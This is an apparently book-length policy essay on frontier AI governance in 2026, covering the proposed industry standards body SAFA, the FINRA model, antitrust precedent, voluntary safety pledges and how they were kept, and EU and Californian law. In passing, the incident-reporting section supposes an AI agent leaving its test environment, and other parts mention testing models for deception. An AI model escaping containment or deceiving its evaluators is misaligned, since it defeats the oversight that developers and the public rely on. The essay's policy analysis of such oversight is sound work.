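In the summer of 2026 the heads of three leading developers each called for outside control of the most powerful models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares their plans. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency, like the one that oversees aviation, with the power from its first day to block a release. OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed a US-led international forum that would certify companies and countries. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis preferred an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA),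 which regulates US brokers.

Hassabis published the proposal on 14 July in an essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* describes how it would work:

1. Developers voluntarily share a model with the body up to 30 days before release.
2. The body tests the model for deception and for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities.
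3. Once the tests have proved effective, developers have to pass them before they can release a model in the United States.

Under Hassabis's plan, independent members would hold a majority on the board, and the rules would cover open and closed models from every country. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew. Like the light launch in the earlier model of adoption, the plan would start with few demands and add compulsory ones later. Unlike in that model, the US government would eventually make the safety test a condition of entering the market, so developers couldn't skip it and keep their customers.

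The government seemed receptive at first. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported on 20 July that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator. According to Thomas, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had reportedly helped develop a version that would answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises FINRA. Three days later, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration could soon agree on such a body.

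A draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration and had stalled by the end of the summer, according to press reports summarised by 财联社. Another Chinese news report, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the failure to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Zuckerberg also reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). 李, citing unnamed sources, says the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

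The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported, also from unnamed sources, that the three companies began their discussions before Amodei publicly called for coordination on 12 September. On 15 September, OpenAI said publicly that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, confirmed the companies had been in contact for weeks.

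On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch the body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. These details come from unnamed people familiar with the plan. OpenAI has publicly confirmed only the work towards a standards body. No launch appears to have been reported by 5 December 2026, so SAFA is best regarded as a plan.

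### What the authority would do

The descriptions of SAFA's functions also rest on unnamed sources. According to 李, it would:

- support outside testing of models before release;
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- specify how developers should carry out the voluntary safety promises they have already made;
- accredit independent auditors.

Anthropic and OpenAI each negotiated terms with their own outside assessors, which is why METR and Transluce have such different access. An accrediting body could correct this weakness by setting minimum terms, for example on what a company may redact, and withdrawing its approval from any assessor who accepted less.

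Demand for auditors is also likely to grow. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment in September that calls for independent audits but has no announced enforcement mechanism. Some body will have to decide which auditors count as independent. If the audited companies fund that body, it will have much the same conflict of interest as an auditor paid by its client.

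Common rules for reporting incidents would make companies' records easier to compare. Suppose one developer reports every time an AI agent leaves its test environment, and another reports only the cases that damage someone else's property. The first will look more dangerous because it is more open. With a shared definition, companies would no longer look worse for being open, as long as someone can check that they report what it covers.

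Much of the design was still open in late September:

| Question | What press reports say |
|---|---|
| Will SAFA test models itself? | The working group is still discussing it |
| How will it divide the work with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)? | Undecided; some in the group want more testing than CAISI can do |
| Who can join? | Undecided |
| What happens to a developer that breaks the rules? | The companies haven't set out any enforcement powers |
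| Who will run it? | The group has discussed several people but hasn't approached all of them |

The line about enforcement in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) matters most for whether a safety norm would spread. SAFA could publish excellent tests and still have no more power over a reluctant developer than the Frontier Model Forum has. A person who had worked with the Forum made a similar point, telling reporters that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding a new organisation.

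The reported candidates also show how hard it will be to find independent experts. Two possible scientific advisers, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, know the subject well, but Barnes runs METR, which might itself need SAFA's accreditation, and Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. A smaller developer might reasonably want to know who else would be involved.

### Where FINRA gets its force

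FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that sets and enforces rules for its members. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to it. FINRA examines these firms and can fine, suspend or expel them. In 2021, it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million. A firm that disputes a decision can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

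New rules also need the SEC's approval, and the SEC can "abrogate, add to, and delete from" existing ones. Thomas describes a similar arrangement for the electricity grid, where a federal commission can order the industry's own body to propose a standard on a particular subject.

| Source of force | FINRA | A purely private AI body |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for almost all brokers who serve the public | Voluntary |
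| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion, with legal force | Only those that members accept by contract |
| Supervision | The SEC approves the rules and can change them | None |
| Funding | The industry | The industry |

A purely private body would therefore be funded the way FINRA is but lack its legal powers. It could still write fines into its membership contract, but members could leave. Suppose that skipping a safety test saves a developer $50 million, and that membership is worth $20 million to it in reputation and sales. A $60 million fine would not deter the developer, because it could resign before skipping the test, lose only the $20 million, and come out $30 million ahead. The most the body can make a member lose is the fine or the value of membership, whichever is smaller. A broker that leaves FINRA has to give up most of its business, so membership is worth a great deal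 to brokers.

Customers could make membership of a private AI body more valuable. Thomas suggests that the US government buy AI only from developers that follow approved standards, which it could require without a new law from Congress. Insurers or large companies could make similar demands. In the earlier model, they would be gatekeepers, and their influence would depend on how much of a developer's business they control.

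Supervision affects the quality of the rules as well as their enforcement. Thomas argues that without pressure, an industry body's best strategy is to write one set of rules that meets the legal minimum and then stop. If a supervisor will otherwise write its own rules, companies have a reason to keep improving theirs. SAFA would have no such supervisor. Its founders might fear that Congress would act after a serious accident, but that threat is much vaguer than an order with a deadline.

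Steele (2026), in an article for the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, is more sceptical, arguing from the example of finance that self-regulatory bodies can have a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. FINRA is consistent with this view, since it works alongside the SEC, which also makes rules and brings cases itself.

The best argument for a private standards body is its political independence. US presidents can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so any federal supervisor may change course with each administration. Thomas would protect the standards body by giving it a board that the president can't dismiss. A private body would already be protected from a president who wanted weaker rules, but it would have nobody to turn to when a powerful member refused to comply.

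### Who pays and who decides which models count

In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails, but wrote that "the dispute is over who writes them" and over who gets to take part.

Part of this objection is about fixed costs. Suppose that complying with a safety standard costs every company $20 million a year, whatever its size, mostly for security staff, test runs and lawyers. That is 0.1% of revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion a year and 20% for one that earns $100 million. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already employ most of the people they would need. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development has warned that high fixed costs and scarce computing power already make it hard to enter the AI market, according to Cailian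 Press (财联社).

Developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have further difficulties because they may earn little or nothing from each copy. They also can't monitor how people use a model on their own computers, or withdraw it if a danger appears later. A rule that required developers to monitor every user could therefore exclude open-weight developers without mentioning them, since OpenAI could follow it routinely for ChatGPT but no one could follow it for a downloadable model.

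The objection also concerns who defines a "frontier" model. SAFA would reportedly write the criteria for which models need assessment. According to 李, the first round isn't expected to include Meta or many open-source developers, although they could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. This spares them the cost of assessment for now, but they may have no vote on rules they later have to follow.

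Being left out can hurt a company's sales too. Hassabis told Axios that the "frontier" designation would be "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have". If government departments or banks required approved models, a company outside the scheme would lose those customers even if its model was just as safe.

Thomas's main reply on cost is a high threshold. His proposed rules would initially apply to developers with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic calculations that computers perform in training. For a standard language model, a common estimate of the number is

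C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training text. A model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens needs about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, so its developer would be exempt. At the same amount of text, a model would need roughly 830 billion parameters to reach the threshold. Few small companies can afford that. For a company that spends $500 million on a training run, $20 million in compliance costs adds 4%, and Thomas considers such costs minor beside the price of computing power.

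This reply is convincing as long as danger depends on the size of the training run. Thomas acknowledges that computing power is an imprecise measure of what a model can do and wants to replace it with a test of capability. If smaller models then become able to help with serious cyberattacks, the threshold will have to include companies for which $20 million is a lot of money.

Funding the body more fairly is relatively easy. Suppose it costs $200 million a year. If ten developers split the cost equally, each pays $20 million. Thomas proposes that providers of computing power instead add a small charge to their sales. On $200 billion of sales, the rate would be 0.1%, and a laboratory that buys $50 million of computing power would pay $50,000. Each laboratory would still pay its own compliance costs. For open-weight models, Thomas also proposes a public registry with publicly funded tests,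 so that each company using a model wouldn't have to repeat them.

Fair representation is harder to arrange. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, so the industry governors need at least two public governors to reach a majority of the full board. Thomas recommends a similar balance for AI, with developers electing the industry governors so that no company is guaranteed a seat. He would also have the government supervisor set the threshold, because established companies would want to set it to their own advantage. The founders of SAFA could copy the board's structure, but they have no government supervisor to set the threshold.

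Leaving rivals out could also weaken safety. Hassabis thinks that open models beyond any government's control could have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities within 18 months. If he is right, exempting open-weight developers to protect competition would leave a serious gap. Giving them a say in the tests seems better than exempting them or imposing rules they had no part in writing. Hassabis's proposal included open-source representatives on the board.

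### A rival set of guidelines

Other technology companies formed the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026 to promote safety and security, as SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) reported. Eight days later, the alliance had more than 120 members and had proposed its own guidelines, called SAFE, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

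The Alliance has many more members than SAFA has founders, which weakens any claim by three companies to represent the whole industry. However, joining the Alliance doesn't show that a member follows the guidelines.

The market tends to settle on one protocol because a developer that picks a less popular one loses connections. Developers don't face that pressure with safety guidelines, so they can pick the less demanding set and still advertise that they follow an industry standard. If SAFA required an outside test and the Alliance required only a self-assessment, many developers would presumably choose the self-assessment. But a second body gives excluded companies somewhere to go, and it could expose a rule that protects SAFA's founders more than the public. An agreement to recognise each other's tests would keep some of that benefit, provided the tests were about equally strict.

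### Boilers, plastic pipes and competition law

American antitrust law has dealt with biased standards for decades. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal without a detailed inquiry. But they usually weigh a technical standard's benefits against its harm to competition, because common standards often make products better or safer.

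*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. Hydrolevel had developed a new version and won a customer from the leading manufacturer. The engineers' society published a safety code that most states had written into law, and an executive of the leading manufacturer was vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part. The scheme went roughly like this:

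1. The executive and the subcommittee's chairman helped to draft a letter asking the society about devices with a time delay, like Hydrolevel's.
2. The society passed the letter to the chairman, who prepared the answer.
3. The answer suggested that such a device didn't meet the code.
4. The leading manufacturer's salespeople used the answer to discourage customers from buying from Hydrolevel.

The Supreme Court held the society liable, although the society hadn't approved the scheme or gained from it. The two volunteers had appeared to speak with its authority, and the society was in the best position to prevent such abuse. Similarly, if a Google engineer on a SAFA committee interpreted a vague rule to disqualify a competitor's model, SAFA could be liable along with Google.

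*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned the abuse of a vote on a technical standard. A fire safety association published an electrical code that many governments adopted. One of its expert panels had approved plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electric wires, but the full membership had to confirm the decision at its annual meeting. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the competing plastic product, and the meeting rejected it by 394 votes to 390.

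The steel company argued that it was in effect lobbying the governments that used the code, and antitrust law generally permits lobbying. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the association was a private body whose members included companies with a financial interest in the result. It accepted that private standards can help competition, but only if they rest on expert judgement and the procedures keep biased members from controlling the process. Under this reasoning, an AI standards body is less likely to violate antitrust law if it publishes the evidence for its tests, gives excluded companies a hearing and prevents founders from outvoting everyone else.

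Procedures matter even more when members act against an outsider. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange ordered its members to cut their direct telephone lines to a Texas broker who wasn't a member, without giving the broker an explanation or a hearing. The Supreme Court found that this violated the Sherman Act. SAFA's founders could give its rules more force by jointly refusing to supply cloud computing or other services to developers that fail its tests, but such a refusal is also one of the most likely ways for them to end up in court.

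A 2004 law gives standards organisations limited protection from antitrust damages. Successful plaintiffs normally receive three times their losses, but an organisation that has notified the government of its work owes only the actual amount. The organisation must use open and balanced procedures with a right of appeal, so a body controlled by three founders might struggle to qualify. The law doesn't protect the companies that take part.

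### Agreeing on a test and agreeing to slow down

Competitors can agree on how to measure a danger and still compete on everything else. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all used the same hacking test and published the results, each would still decide when to release a model, what to charge and what to do about a bad score. But if they agreed to stop training for six months, they would remove part of the competition between them. The table ranks some possible agreements from lowest to highest legal risk, though a court would look at the details of each.

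| Agreement between competitors | What each company still decides |
|---|---|
| Use the same safety test and publish the results | Whether and when to release |
| Let only accredited auditors run the test | Whether and when to release, but not who tests |
| Release no model that fails the test | When to release a model that passes |
| Train no stronger model for six months | Very little about the pace of development |

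The third agreement is the difficult one because a shared pass mark can be an ordinary safety standard, like a crash test for cars, but if the companies set it so that none of their next models can pass, it has almost the same effect as an agreement to stop. Hassabis's proposed body would both test models and coordinate a slowdown, so doubts about whether coordinating a slowdown is legal might discourage companies from cooperating on testing.

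A good motive doesn't make an anticompetitive agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because, in its view, Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, and engineers who wanted an exception had to ask Congress for one.

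That strictness makes sense because companies can also agree to be slow about safety. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring since the 1950s to delay pollution-control equipment. The carmakers had presented their arrangement as cooperation on a public problem. They settled the case without a trial.

Public statements can raise the same legal question. When Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis all supported the idea, according to The Straits Times. If customers of their companies sued, they could argue that this support amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

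The customers would have a difficult case to make. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have to allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and similar conduct by several companies isn't enough. Four executives who share a fear could each call for a slowdown without having agreed on one. But if one executive says "we will slow down if you do" and a rival publicly answers "yes," the exchange comes closer to an offer and acceptance. The customers would also need to show a loss, such as paying the same price for models that improved more slowly. Such a lawsuit wouldn't challenge shared tests, but the risk of one could lead lawyers to advise executives to say less about any kind of cooperation.

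Companies probably don't need an antitrust exemption to use a common hacking test, but they probably do need one to pause jointly. Thomas wants Congress to exempt safety coordination from antitrust law as part of a law setting up a supervised body. Until then, he suggests, the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which can shield such agreements from antitrust liability.

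The case against a formal exemption for tests is fairly strong, because existing law already allows competitors to write reasonable standards. An exemption could also protect conversations that begin with safety and move on to release dates or prices. A supervised exemption, like the one Thomas proposes, would reduce this danger because government officials could see what the companies had agreed to.

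Even without an exemption, companies can ask the Justice Department whether it intends to challenge a planned agreement. A favourable answer would reassure them that the government is unlikely to sue, but customers or rivals still could. For shared tests, the remaining risk is probably small enough to accept. A company asked to join a pause would face more legal risk, and it would also have to trust that its rivals had stopped.

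## How voluntary commitments compare

Companies can also make safety promises without agreeing on a common method. Governments have collected such promises from leading AI developers several times since 2023, and researchers have checked how many the companies kept.

A pledge commits a company to an outcome, such as protecting its models' weights from theft, whereas a technical standard specifies the method. If a company breaks a pledge, its products still work with other products, but it risks its reputation, and perhaps a new law if politicians decide that promises aren't enough.

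In the earlier model, a gatekeeper could threaten to take away n, the benefit of being connected. With a pledge, the threat is R, the damage to a company when people learn that it broke its word. If outsiders notice a breach with probability q, keeping the promise pays when

qR ≥ c − s.

If c = 3 and s = 1, as before, and R = 4, outsiders have to notice half of all breaches for the pledge to hold. If they notice only one in ten, R has to be 20. A pledge can therefore fail because outsiders care too little about breaches or because they notice too few of them.

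### What the companies promised

The Biden administration announced the first set of promises in July 2023, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). There were eight:

1. Test major new models by trying to make them misbehave (red-teaming), using both staff and outside experts.
2. Share information about risks with other companies and governments.
3. Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders.
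4. Reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities.
5. Develop ways to label AI-generated audio and images.
6. Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and suitable uses.
7. Research risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Use AI to help with major problems such as climate change and cancer.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first. Eight more companies, including Adobe, IBM and Nvidia, followed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies said they would start immediately and keep the promises until regulations on the same subjects came into force. Nobody set a deadline or a way to check compliance. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted on the day the first companies signed that some promises called for outside oversight without specifying who would do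 the auditing.

The promises from the Seoul summit in May 2024 were more specific. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, lists sixteen companies, including Samsung, China's Zhipu AI and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Each agreed to publish a frontier safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep risks below them.

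The Seoul text was weaker on verification. Companies would consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate" and explain how outsiders were involved, "if at all". They could also change their approach if they publicly explained why.

The White House accord of September 2026 brought back outside checks. Six developers promised stronger internal controls, independent assessments and review by a board committee. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Duball, but he opposes federal AI legislation, so the companies faced little threat of a federal law. The companies added dates in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each will hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January 2027. The auditors have no deadline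 for finishing their work.

### Which White House promises companies kept

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of the 2023 commitments. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreeing on 363 of the 480 decisions (76%), and the whole team discussed the rest. On average, companies satisfied 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

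A company got no credit for a promise it had kept in private, so the scores measure a mix of compliance and openness. This matters most for security, because a company has good reasons not to describe its defences to potential thieves.

| Promise | Average score | Common format by the end of 2024? |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for AI content | 92%, or 84% among the eight companies with relevant models | Yes, Content Credentials |
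| Public reporting | 64% | Yes, model cards and system cards |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | No |
| Information sharing | 53% | No |
| Red-teaming | 35% | No |
| Help with major problems | 35% | No |
| Rewards for reporting vulnerabilities | 34% | Partly, since many software companies already ran such schemes |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | No |

The two figures for weight security reflect an inconsistency over Palantir, which has zero in the study's text and full marks in its table.

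Wang and colleagues didn't classify the promises by format, and the last column is debatable. Taken at face value, it suggests that formats help. Using the 84% figure for labels, the two promises with a clear common format averaged 74%, and the other six averaged 39%. If the ranking were random, those two would take the top two places once in 28 times. But if the reward schemes also count as having a format, the gap falls from 35 points to about 20. Eight promises aren't strong evidence when reclassifying one of them changes the result that much.

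The method also favours promises that companies keep in public. Researchers can see a label or a model card, but a good security programme is mostly hidden, so labels and model cards would probably have scored higher even if formats made no difference. One of the four indicators for labels also covers work with peers and standards bodies, so a company gets credit for joining a group like C2PA.

Comparing companies on the same promise avoids some of these problems. Of the eight companies with audio or image models, six sat on C2PA's steering committee, and all six got full marks for labels. The two that weren't affiliated with C2PA, Stability AI and Apple, got 75% and 0%. The standard may have helped companies keep the promise, or the companies that already meant to label their content may have been the ones that joined. Two companies outside C2PA are too few to tell which. Full marks also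 didn't mean that the labels reached anyone. Meta got full marks, but Indicator later found that images from meta.ai apparently had no Content Credentials.

A common format didn't guarantee that companies would fill in the safety part. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also serves as advertising, but only five reported safety evaluations, although a model card has room for both. The same thing happened with information sharing. Every company got credit for belonging to a forum on AI safety, which takes little effort, but only OpenAI and Anthropic could show an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government.

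The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The Forum's guidance may have helped, but its members also include some of the largest companies, which have plenty of staff to write public documents, and all six had signed in the first round. Inflection, the only first-round signatory outside the Forum, scored 37%. That is consistent with membership having mattered, but one company is very weak evidence.

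### Who met the Seoul deadline

The promise to publish a safety framework was easier to check because it had a deadline and a visible result. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only four companies with a framework by September 2024. One of them, Magic, wasn't among the original sixteen signatories, so three of the sixteen had already done what they promised.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, checked all sixteen companies when the deadline passed in February. It found that six had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). On METR's list from late 2025, ten of the original sixteen had a framework, the same number that had at least partly complied in February. If they are the same ten, the other six still hadn't caught up by then.

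An increase from three companies to ten is a fairly good result for a promise with no penalty, but the quality was not as good. According to the group's announcement, reproduced in Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), the best grade was a B-, for Anthropic, and six companies got an F. Even OpenAI and Microsoft had vague thresholds.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores measure what the documents promise, and a company may do more or less in practice.

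Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them, where the best answers added up to 75% and the median was 20%. Companies had copied the idea of a framework from one another but not the best parts, even though anyone can read these documents and appointing a risk officer requires no scientific breakthrough.

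Some frameworks have since become more complete. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) links this to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the EU, so the Seoul pledge can't be the whole explanation. The institute still found that the frameworks had "weak teeth".

### The case for pledges

Companies can make pledges quickly. When the 2023 promises came out, the law firm DWT argued in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that binding rules would take time and that the promises gave some accountability in the meantime. Pledges also give researchers something to measure. Researchers could grade sixteen companies on a Seoul deadline only because the companies had accepted one. But companies that sign a pledge quickly may still be slow to carry it out. The 2026 accord had no dates for its first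 two months, and an audit with no end date could take years.

Pledges also cover matters that protocols can't. MCP can make a client prove its identity, but messages between two programs don't show whether an employee could steal a model's weights, or whether managers would delay a profitable release because of a bad test result. These matters are internal to the company, which puts them out of a protocol's reach and also hides them from outsiders. So q is low, and a low score for weight security is about what the inequality predicts.

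Supporters also value the freedom to try different methods before anyone knows which works best. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the 2026 accord as a path towards self-regulation but acknowledges that it leaves questions open. The argument for experimentation is stronger for new problems, such as detecting deception in a model, than for old ones. Other industries have had internal auditors for decades, yet seven of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues studied scored zero on involving an internal auditor.

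### The case against pledges

Critics say the 2023 promises were vaguely worded. Companies committed to "protecting children", for instance. Wang and colleagues gave Meta credit for working with child protection groups, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. Another researcher could reasonably have denied Meta credit. The promises were also nearly identical for every signatory, including companies that mostly don't develop models and so have few weights to protect.

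Vagueness can be fixed, as the Seoul deadline showed, but withdrawal is harder to prevent. Suppose a company loses 2 units of value by keeping a promise, 3 on average by secretly breaking it, and 1 by openly dropping it. The company will drop it. Better monitoring wouldn't help, because it increases only the expected loss from breaking the promise in secret.

According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed their promises to pause. The institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and several reviewers share its concerns, so its letter grades are open to dispute, but the companies' revisions to their own policies are public.

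The companies can argue that the Seoul text allows them to change their approach if they explain why, and Anthropic did explain its revision. On that reading, a company can comply with the Seoul commitments while abandoning the promise in them that many people thought was most important. A public explanation is still useful because rivals and governments can at least respond to it.

A third objection is that pledges make people think the problem is under control. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race would reduce the risks. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg described the 2026 accord as "a start". Who is right depends on whether the accord delays a law that would otherwise have passed. With Congress deadlocked and the president opposed, there was probably little federal legislation to delay when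 the companies signed.

### Making outside testing checkable

Companies have repeatedly promised outside testing, with mixed results. Four developers agreed at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 to let governments test models before release. The following April, Politico reported that three of them hadn't yet given the UK institute pre-release access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). In the study by Wang and colleagues, eight of the 16 companies could show that outsiders had red-teamed their models, but only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that their red-teaming covered every kind of risk named in the promise.

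A standard would have to settle several things that the promises left open:

| Question | Promises so far | What a standard could require |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | "Major" releases or "frontier" models | Every model above a stated capability score |
| Who tests? | "Independent domain experts", or an auditor the company hires | An assessor accredited by another body, with no other income from the company |
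| Which tests? | Broad areas such as biology and cyberattacks | Named tests, with the number of attempts and the tools allowed |
| When? | No minimum period | At least 20 working days of access before release |
| What is published? | No required assessor's report | The assessor's report on the day of release, with every redaction marked |

Suppose a company gives an outside expert two days of access to a new model, then releases the model and publishes nothing from the expert. The company could plausibly claim to have kept the 2023 promise. Under the standard in the table, anyone could see that the report was missing, and the assessor could confirm that the access fell short of the required twenty days.

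The rules about the assessor may matter most. A company could meet the accord's December deadline by signing a contract with the cheapest and least thorough auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors, and an auditor writing in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) warns that careless audit firms could undercut careful ones. The incentive they describe is real, though both work for firms that sell audits and would benefit from rules that kept out cheaper competitors.

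Such a standard would have drawbacks. Developers could train their models for the named tests, which would soon become too easy, as MMLU did. A safer standard would fix the access, timing and publication, and let the assessor choose some of the tests in secret. The standard also wouldn't give a company any new reason to connect with others, so n would still be zero. But it would make breaches easier to notice. With R = 4, raising q from 0.1 to 0.5 would be enough to make keeping the promise worthwhile, unless the company would lose less by withdrawing it.

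## How regulation compares and how it borrows from company practice

A company can withdraw a pledge, but it can't withdraw from a law and keep selling in the same market. Much of the law on advanced AI nevertheless started as voluntary practice. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, set out a simple version of how this happens:

1. Companies experiment with different ways of managing risk.
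2. Best practices emerge.
3. Standards bodies draw on those practices.
4. Lawmakers turn the standards into law.

They warned that the steps often run in parallel. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues expected a similar progression. Several of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, yet they doubted that self-regulation would be enough unless a government enforced the standards.

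In April and May 2023, Schuett and colleagues also invited 92 experts to assess 50 possible safety practices for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. They received 51 replies. The list drew on companies' existing practices, companies' plans and researchers' proposals, so it helps to trace where some of today's legal duties came from.

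| Practice | Position in 2023 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before release | Some companies did it | The EU's code of practice requires it; California requires large developers to publish summaries |
| Outside audits of models | Companies had plans for it | The EU's code requires outside testing, with exceptions; California requires large developers to disclose how far outsiders were involved |
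| Incident reporting | Researchers had proposed it | Both require it, with deadlines |
| Telling a government before release | Among the five practices with the least support | Developers must notify the EU about their most advanced models; the US has a voluntary scheme |

Companies did or planned risk assessments and outside audits before lawmakers took them up. Incident reporting seems to have come from researchers instead. Telling a government before release drew only mild agreement, scoring 0.9 on a scale from −2 to 2. Companies had little reason to invent incident reporting or government notification, because both give outsiders a chance to intervene.

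### Safety frameworks in EU and Californian law

Frontier safety frameworks are a better test of the sequence, because companies published theirs first. The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, and stricter ones for models advanced enough to pose "systemic risk", for example by helping people carry out biological or large cyber attacks. The Act states these duties briefly. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to meet them. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025.

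The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) are online copies of the two texts. The table matches their clauses with earlier company practice.

| Earlier company practice | EU Code, safety chapter | SB 53, for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of dangerous capability | Measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached | The framework must describe the developer's thresholds, which may have several tiers |
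| New tests after a set increase in effective compute | Lighter tests at trigger points the company chooses, such as an amount of training compute | No set interval for tests; yearly review of the framework |
| Holding back a model if safeguards aren't ready | Proceed only if the company determines that the risks are acceptable | The framework must describe how risk assessments affect the decision to release |
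| System card | Report to the Commission's AI Office by the release date | Public report by the release date; a system card can serve as the report |
| Security for model weights | Named measures, such as a register of every copy, or others that achieve the same aims | The framework must describe the developer's security practices |

Similar clauses don't prove that lawmakers copied companies, since both could have followed the same advisers. But California's legislature openly drew on company practice. Its findings describe frameworks as an "industry best practice" that the major developers had "already voluntarily established", and add that some developers' reporting wasn't consistent or sufficient. The experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter took feedback from AI companies as well as from civil society and independent specialists.

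Standards bodies played little part because, as Fort found, they had produced little for the most capable models. The companies' promises at the Seoul summit partly filled that gap, so frameworks went from company practice to a pledge and then to law in about two years.

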